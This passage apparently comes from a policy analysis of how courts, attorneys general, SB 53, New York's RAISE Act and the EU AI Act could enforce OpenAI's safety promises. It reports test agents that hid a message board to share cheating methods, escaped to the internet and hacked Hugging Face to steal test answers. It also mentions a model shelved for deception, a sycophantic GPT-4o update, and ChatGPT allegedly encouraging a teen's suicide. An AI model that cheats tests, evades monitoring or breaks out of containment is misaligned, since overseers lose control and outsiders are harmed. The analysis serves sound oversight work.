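A victory for Musk might not have settled the safety claims either. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety after Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, and that it had enriched insiders and stopped sharing its technology openly. The jury could have found a breach of trust for any of these reasons. Unless the verdict form included a separate question about safety reviews, nobody would have known whether the jurors believed Murati, Altman or neither.

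### A breach of charitable duty

An attorney general could bring a narrower case under charity law. People who run a nonprofit owe it duties of care, loyalty and faithfulness to its mission. A chief executive who knowingly gave directors false information about a safety approval would probably have breached those duties.

David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits who testified for Musk, said that a board could not accept a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 by then, but this opinion is hardly controversial, since a board cannot supervise someone who misleads it.

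This legal theory suits the claim about the three enhancements best. An attorney general can demand the records needed to check the claim, and would not have to show that GPT-4 harmed anyone. She also would not face the objection OpenAI's lawyers made to Musk, that he had no charitable trust to enforce because he had given his money without conditions.

That duty would be harder to use against a hasty release. Courts generally give directors and executives wide freedom to make decisions in good faith, including bad ones. If Altman honestly believed that a week was enough to test GPT-4o, a judge would be unlikely to call the release disloyal. Microsoft, which ran the test in India, owed no such duty to OpenAI's charity, so it would be largely beyond the reach of such a claim.

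A court could therefore rule that Altman had misled his directors without deciding whether the two other enhancements needed approval. It could also reject the case because he had made an honest mistake, which would leave the weakness in the approval process unchanged.

### Safety promises as consumer deception

Consumer protection law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. A company may be free not to test its products, but it can't legally advertise tests it didn't run. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, has long treated broken privacy promises this way. In 2014, for example, the messaging company Snapchat settled charges that it had deceived users by promising that their messages would disappear.

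Several states are now trying a similar approach with OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states accuse OpenAI of ignoring warnings from whistleblowers and of hurrying from one model to the next "with insufficient safety testing" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of their examples concern harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice or encouragement of suicide.

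These are accusations, and the suits had only just begun. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight separate investigations that reached the same result. But the states can demand OpenAI's records, and nine courts may now consider what the company told the public about safety and what it knew.

The complaint that OpenAI skipped most of its promised tests of specially trained models shows how the theory might work. A court could compare the promise with the test records. OpenAI could answer that the framework described its intentions, that it had reserved the right to change its methods, and that hardly any customers had read it. The last answer is serious because a statement generally has to matter to customers before it counts as deception.

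The India claim fits this theory badly. OpenAI and Microsoft had not told the public about the safety board in 2022, so a Bing user in India could hardly have relied on the board's approval. Microsoft later falsely told a newspaper that it had not used GPT-4, but it did not say this to sell anything.

Deception law also concerns whether a company's conduct matches its words, so a company could avoid liability by testing more or by promising less. A court could find that OpenAI exaggerated how thoroughly it tested GPT-4o without deciding how thorough the tests should have been.

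### Negligence and the suits over GPT-4o

The most direct legal challenge to GPT-4o's testing comes from people who say the model hurt them. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had taken his own life that April. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him and helped him plan it, and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch before Google's event.

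OpenAI denied responsibility. In its answer that November, the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Many similar suits followed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that is among the Raines' lawyers, has worked with other firms to file about a dozen. Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, a California procedure for handling similar cases together, now covers many of them. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the group filed four more in October 2026 and expected them to join the proceeding. One of the four alleges that OpenAI's negligence led to the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)). Bernard and Hendrix mention no verdict in the proceeding.

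To win a claim of negligence, a family must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A jury may therefore have to decide how much testing a careful company would have done before it released GPT-4o. The jury would not need a written minimum standard for testing. Juries regularly make such judgments about car makers and hospitals, with help from experts on both sides. The families' lawyers can also demand the test plan, the logs and the messages about the launch date, which are most of the records an investigator would want.

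Causation is hard to prove because none of the severe-risk tests in the disputed week measured how the model would treat a suicidal teenager over months of conversation. Even if OpenAI had spent three months on those tests, it might have released the same model with the same fault. A family would do better to argue that OpenAI failed to test for this danger, which a jury could accept without deciding whether the week was too short.

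The Raines also claim that the product itself was defective. On such a claim, a jury can find a company liable for a dangerous design even if the company was careful, so the Raines could win without any finding about testing. The parties could also settle, as happens in most civil cases, and the records might then stay secret.

A negligence claim requires an injury. No one has shown that the test in India injured a user, so no user has a case. The NRC could act at Millstone without an injury, but a jury in a negligence case cannot act without one.

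### Whether anyone could have decided

A court could have ruled on the claim that Altman misinformed the directors, so the premise that no authority could rule on the claims is too broad. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervised OpenAI as a charity throughout the period and could have gone to court over a breach of duty. They may have lacked a detailed complaint. Journalists didn't report the story of the three enhancements until 2025, by which time both offices were busy with the restructuring. The former directors knew about it much earlier and could have complained to either office.

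The premise that no authority could rule is closer to the truth about the India test. If the safety board's rules were part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI could perhaps have asked a court or an arbitrator to rule on whether Microsoft broke them. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and a public dispute would have embarrassed both companies. No outsider had the right to bring such a case. A government agency could have established what happened, but it had no safety rule to apply and so could not have found that Microsoft broke the law.

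A San Francisco jury might now rule on GPT-4o's testing, but it would do so more than two years after the launch. It would hear about the tests only because someone had died, and it would have to decide whether better testing would have prevented that death. In May 2024, an employee who thought a week of testing was too short had nobody outside the company to ask for a check before the launch.

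## Finding a remedy: what a proven claim could lead to, before and after the laws of 2025

If an authority had found in June 2024 that Microsoft gave people in India access to GPT-4 too early, or that OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a test unfinished, the finding would have changed little unless the authority could also order a remedy. To protect the public, it might delay a release, fine the company, or order it to repeat the tests, withdraw the model or correct a false statement. The employee who reported the problem may need her job back, her lost pay, or release from an agreement that keeps her quiet.

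### What anyone could have ordered between 2023 and 2025

Only the companies could have ordered a delay or new tests, because no American agency could hold back an AI model over how its developer had tested it. Regulators could, however, force a withdrawal on other grounds. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI switched off ChatGPT there for about a month while it made changes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had made several companies delete AI models trained on improperly collected data. Both agencies were enforcing rules on personal data, which would not have applied to a developer that had only skipped a safety review.

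A correction would have been the easiest remedy and, for the India test, perhaps the most useful. Microsoft could have said in one sentence that the model was GPT-4 after all. But neither investor protection law nor consumer protection law gave an agency clear grounds to demand a correction.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most leverage, because OpenAI wanted their consent to its restructuring. In September 2025 they told its board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI’s charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). The next month they obtained conditions that the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) calls "concessions". The term is accurate because OpenAI agreed to the conditions in a negotiation,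 without any ruling that it had done wrong.

An employee's prospects were no better. California's general whistleblower law could have helped her recover her job and pay only if she had reasonable grounds to think she was reporting illegal conduct. That was hard to argue when the conduct was a skipped review. The most valuable remedy OpenAI's former staff received was release from their non-disparagement agreements. The company granted that release, so it could set the terms.

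### Why dismissal was too blunt

The directors who believed Sam Altman had misinformed them had one powerful remedy, which was to dismiss him. Dismissal suited a complete loss of trust, but not a single missed review. It does nothing about a model that people are already using, and directors can't adjust it to the offence, since a chief executive loses his job whether he gave them one wrong figure or lied for years. In November 2023 the dismissal threatened the whole company, and the staff focused on saving the company rather than on what the safety board had approved.

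The directors could have tried something milder, such as barring the release of any new GPT-4 feature until the safety board had sent them a copy of its approval, or having an outsider check the approvals every few months. A financial penalty would have been difficult because Altman, as he told the Senate in May 2023, held no equity in OpenAI that they could withhold. An order to Altman also would not have bound Microsoft.

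In the directors' defence, most supervision depends on honest reports from the chief executive, and they no longer believed his. But a copy sent straight from the safety board would have avoided that problem. The Preparedness Framework later gave OpenAI's directors a more proportionate remedy, letting them reverse a release without removing the chief executive.

### Withdrawals and delays that OpenAI chose

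OpenAI has shown that it can withdraw a model quickly. It released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. This was technically simple because ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls, so engineers could return users to the previous version. OpenAI later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch. It launched the update anyway because its other tests and trial users' reactions looked good.

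It can also hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal. The Journal had learned that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In August OpenAI had already delayed an earlier Astra model because of its hacking abilities. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the models it was preparing for release for two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

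OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that a regulator's order to delay or withdraw a model is unworkable. Such an order could still anger users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. A developer also loses some control over a model once it has shared the weights. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to end the trial in India, but probably could not have ended it alone.

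A company that delays voluntarily also has to worry that its rivals won't. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that others would follow OpenAI's example, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" An order that applied to every company would remove much of that worry.

### California's SB 53

California passed the first American law to make AI companies follow their own safety policies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill that would have required some models to be safety-tested before release. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

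The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

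The words "comply with" turn a company's promise into a legal duty, and legislators did not have to decide what the promise should be. A large developer also has to:

- publish a report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model, summarising the risk tests, their results and the role of outside evaluators
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable
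- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company in the top category, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section doesn't authorize orders to delay a model or run new tests, but the attorney general can still ask for them under other laws.

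SB 53 does more for employees. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such reports. In court, the employee must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff.

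The special protection leaves out contractors and most employees. But the law also makes it illegal to break a published framework, so any employee who reports a violation to the government can now rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees who go to a newspaper or a private safety group still have no such protection.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can use it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendments removed the requirement for a yearly independent audit, the protections for whistleblowers, and the ban on releasing a model that created "an unreasonable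 risk of critical harm".

The ban would have been the closest thing in American law to a rule against hasty releases, since a court could have considered whether a developer had tested enough to know the risk. It would also have required judges to decide what risk is reasonable, which is partly a scientific question. California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* instead both include the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This expresses the legislators' intent, but neither law makes due care an enforceable duty.

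New York did add a specialised regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law and share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The office can also write rules, including further reporting requirements. It could perhaps require companies to submit the dates of their safety tests, which would answer one of the main open questions about GPT-4o.

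The EU AI Act gives a regulator stronger powers than either state law. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI has signed a voluntary code of practice under which a developer shows compliance by following a safety framework and giving the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release.

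The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act also allowed it to impose fines from August 2026, so by December 2026 it had held these powers for only about four months. How firmly it will use them is unclear.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework | Yes, and the company must publish it | Yes, with requirements copied from California's | Yes for companies that signed the code, which give the framework to the AI Office |
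| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Special protection for some safety staff, general law for other employees | No special section after the amendments | EU whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the Act |
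| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Federal challenge by December 2026 | The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws | The same | None, because American federal law cannot override it |

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Cooley pointed out in March 2026 that the two state laws stand until Congress or a court acts, and neither appears to have blocked them since.

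### The India test under SB 53

SB 53 does not apply to events in 2022, and GPT-4 was probably too small for the law to cover. OpenAI never disclosed how much computing it used for GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research group, estimated about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU threshold but well below California's threshold of 10^26. What follows therefore assumes that the same events happened today with a model above California's threshold.

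The first difficulty is whether Microsoft's trial would count as deployment. Under Senate Bill No. 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Microsoft could argue that it gave a small group in India access mainly to evaluate the model. A court could examine the plans for the trial. They would support Microsoft's argument if it had recorded the users' conversations and had engineers study them, but not if it had simply added the model to Bing and counted how many people came back.

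The second difficulty is that OpenAI trained the model and Microsoft ran the trial. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework for its own models, so Microsoft would not break the law merely by ignoring a joint board's decision about OpenAI's model. OpenAI might break it if its framework required the board's approval for releases by partners, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't mention the joint board. The central question about India, whether Microsoft needed approval, would probably remain undecided.

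California could more easily decide whether OpenAI published a report on the model in time. OpenAI gave the model to Microsoft, which is also a third party. If it did so mainly for use in Bing, that was itself a deployment, and OpenAI would have had to publish the report by then. A court could compare the dates of the deployment and the report. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws don't apply outside the state, but this would be less of an obstacle here because OpenAI would have made its decisions in San Francisco.

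### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o under SB 53

According to Mira Murati, the safety board reviewed the new model, so California would have no skipped review to punish. SB 53 would help more if the model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, had been released without a review. In 2023 there was no public text on when a modified model needed new safety checks. Developers must now describe in their frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new public report. A lawyer who wanted to exempt GPT-4 Turbo from reporting would have to apply a published test, and California could dispute the result in court.

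Altman's reported statement to Murati is harder to fit under the law. SB 53 bans false statements by a developer about its compliance, and the ban isn't limited to public statements. But when one executive misinforms another in private, it is odd to call that a statement by the company, and OpenAI could argue that Altman had misunderstood the lawyers in good faith.

The law would make the biggest difference for GPT-4o, whose system card OpenAI published twelve weeks after launch. Today the company would have to publish the test summaries by launch day, and a judge could establish a breach from the dates alone. GPT-4.1 came out without a system card, and the same rule would settle that complaint if the model was new or substantially modified and above the threshold.

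California could also decide whether OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a required test unfinished, since the framework demanded a rating before release. It could rule on the missing tests of specially trained models for the same reason. It still couldn't decide whether one week of testing was too short, because SB 53 sets no minimum and OpenAI promised none. The EU's code comes closer to covering this, since it calls for qualified evaluation teams with adequate resources. An official would have to judge what is adequate, but could ask for the logs and have the model tested again.

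SB 53 also gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. A developer that promises twelve tests and runs eleven has broken the law, but it probably would not have if it had promised only "appropriate testing". The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but generally only requires the company to describe how it "approaches" them. Public criticism of vague frameworks and the need to justify material changes give companies some reason to be specific, though perhaps not a strong one.

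### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first known complaint that OpenAI had broken the law. It said the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered special protections against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

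OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

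A court could decide this dispute. The judge could read the framework, hear why OpenAI wrote it that way and look at how the company treated earlier models. The clarification helps OpenAI because the company explained its reading when it released the model rather than after someone complained. But a rule does little to restrain a company that can settle the rule's meaning in its report on the model in question. The judge might also have to decide whether the clarification was really a change to the framework, which would need its own published justification.

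OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. Senate Bill No. 53 does not treat a statement as misleading if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with the framework. If the judge preferred the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI could owe a penalty even if it had believed its own reading was correct.

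No public ruling has followed. The Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty, because only the attorney general can, and he may have had good reasons not to pursue an ambiguous case. Outside critics now have a law to cite, but unlike people who take a concern to the NRC, they can't make anyone respond.

### The agents that escaped in 2026

A more serious case followed in May and June 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills set up a hidden message board to share ways to cheat, and eventually got onto the internet. Staff noticed and cleaned up the system, but the agents escaped again two days later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI's staff learned of the second escape only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

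#### The highest risk level

Several safety experts thought the models had reached "critical", the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said it "looks awfully like" the unreleased model met the definition. The Midas Project's founder agreed but saw room for doubt. One part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have been severe enough.

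OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a public technical report and a review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The Midas Project also raised its February complaint again. These agents had worked independently for days, so the extra safeguards seemed to apply even under OpenAI's reading of the framework.

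Nolan describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, which it was when OpenAI wrote it. California can now penalise the company for breaking the framework if OpenAI uses it to comply with SB 53.

#### Why the incident did not have to be reported

The break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web. The law's text supports this fairly clearly for disclosure. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody reported any. One kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring out such deception. A lawyer might still argue that the incident qualified, because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception.

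The enforcement rules might still apply. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and the developer must comply with the framework whether or not it has released the models. If OpenAI's framework required safeguards that the agents lacked, California could argue that this was a violation.

In August, OpenAI asked for a tougher SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Calvin welcomed the request but found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", because the company had backed the bill only after Newsom signed it. The request matters because SB 53 barely covers training and testing. Its public reports are due when a model is released, and these agents did their damage while one of the models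 involved was still unreleased.

#### Two employees' warnings

In late September The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had raised the problem with top executives months earlier. In emails the newspaper saw, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

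These warnings are stronger evidence than most of the complaints about GPT-4o, because the employees wrote them down before anything went wrong. SB 53 might have protected these employees from retaliation, since it covers safety staff who report certain dangers to a manager. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. An email to an executive doesn't trigger the updates or the sharing with directors. If the employees had used the channel, the directors should have heard about the problem within about three months, but the law would not have required anyone to slow the tests.

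### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Government investigators moved faster than they had over GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI in August that it may have broken the law and must keep its records, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A multistate letter of 4 August from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for not confirming that its test environment was "secure and isolated". The FTC opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan. The FTC can pursue deceptive claims about safety, but it has announced no finding.

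California opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite having evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

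The front page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta may have chosen them because they allow more than a fine. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. If he wins, the court could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. In 2024, no government body had the prospect of obtaining such an order.

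OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar incidents, which gives his first point some support. That is a reason to sue more companies or write a general rule, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own safeguards were adequate.

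The two sides also disagree about access to the facts. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legitimate objections, because an account of how agents broke out of a test could help others do the same. A judge can read disputed records privately and decide what the company must hand over. But having to ask a judge makes a subpoena much weaker than an inspector's right to enter a nuclear plant and read the logs.

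### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day The New York Times reported the employees' warnings, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Each company promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Koch and his co-authors quote that phrase in arguing that the accord leaves companies to police themselves.

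On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the promise. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

An auditor with full access could have resolved much of the GPT-4o dispute and told the directors how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved. An auditor's usefulness depends heavily on things like whether the company can dismiss her, whether she can interview staff alone and who reads her report. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they check, and their work is useful partly because the law sets accounting standards and punishes false accounts. The accord contains no comparable penalty. The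 attorney general might be able to act on a false statement about an audit under SB 53, but he couldn't use the accord to order a company to accept the auditor's advice.

Koch and his co-authors doubt that a voluntary system can work, because a company will share what it likes and hide the rest. They point out that OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers two days after signing. OpenAI denies punishing them for raising concerns. The dispute is a reason to have a written rule on what staff may tell an auditor.

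### Federal bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, but none had become law. According to a comparison published that month in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force. The regulator could then order a delay, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done in May 2024.

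Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Settling a claim like the one about India would then require comparing the approval date with the first day of use, if the law counted limited trials as releases. The act could also delay the release of harmless models if the regulator had too few experts to test them.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator but set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator might block a model it found dangerous, but an employee who complained about a one-week test could still cite no federal rule on how thorough the test should have been.

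The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch tests as they happened, much as NRC inspectors can at a nuclear plant, instead of reconstructing them from memories and leaked emails. Developers would also be liable for harm their models unintentionally caused others, which would give a victim such as Hugging Face a clearer route to compensation. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.
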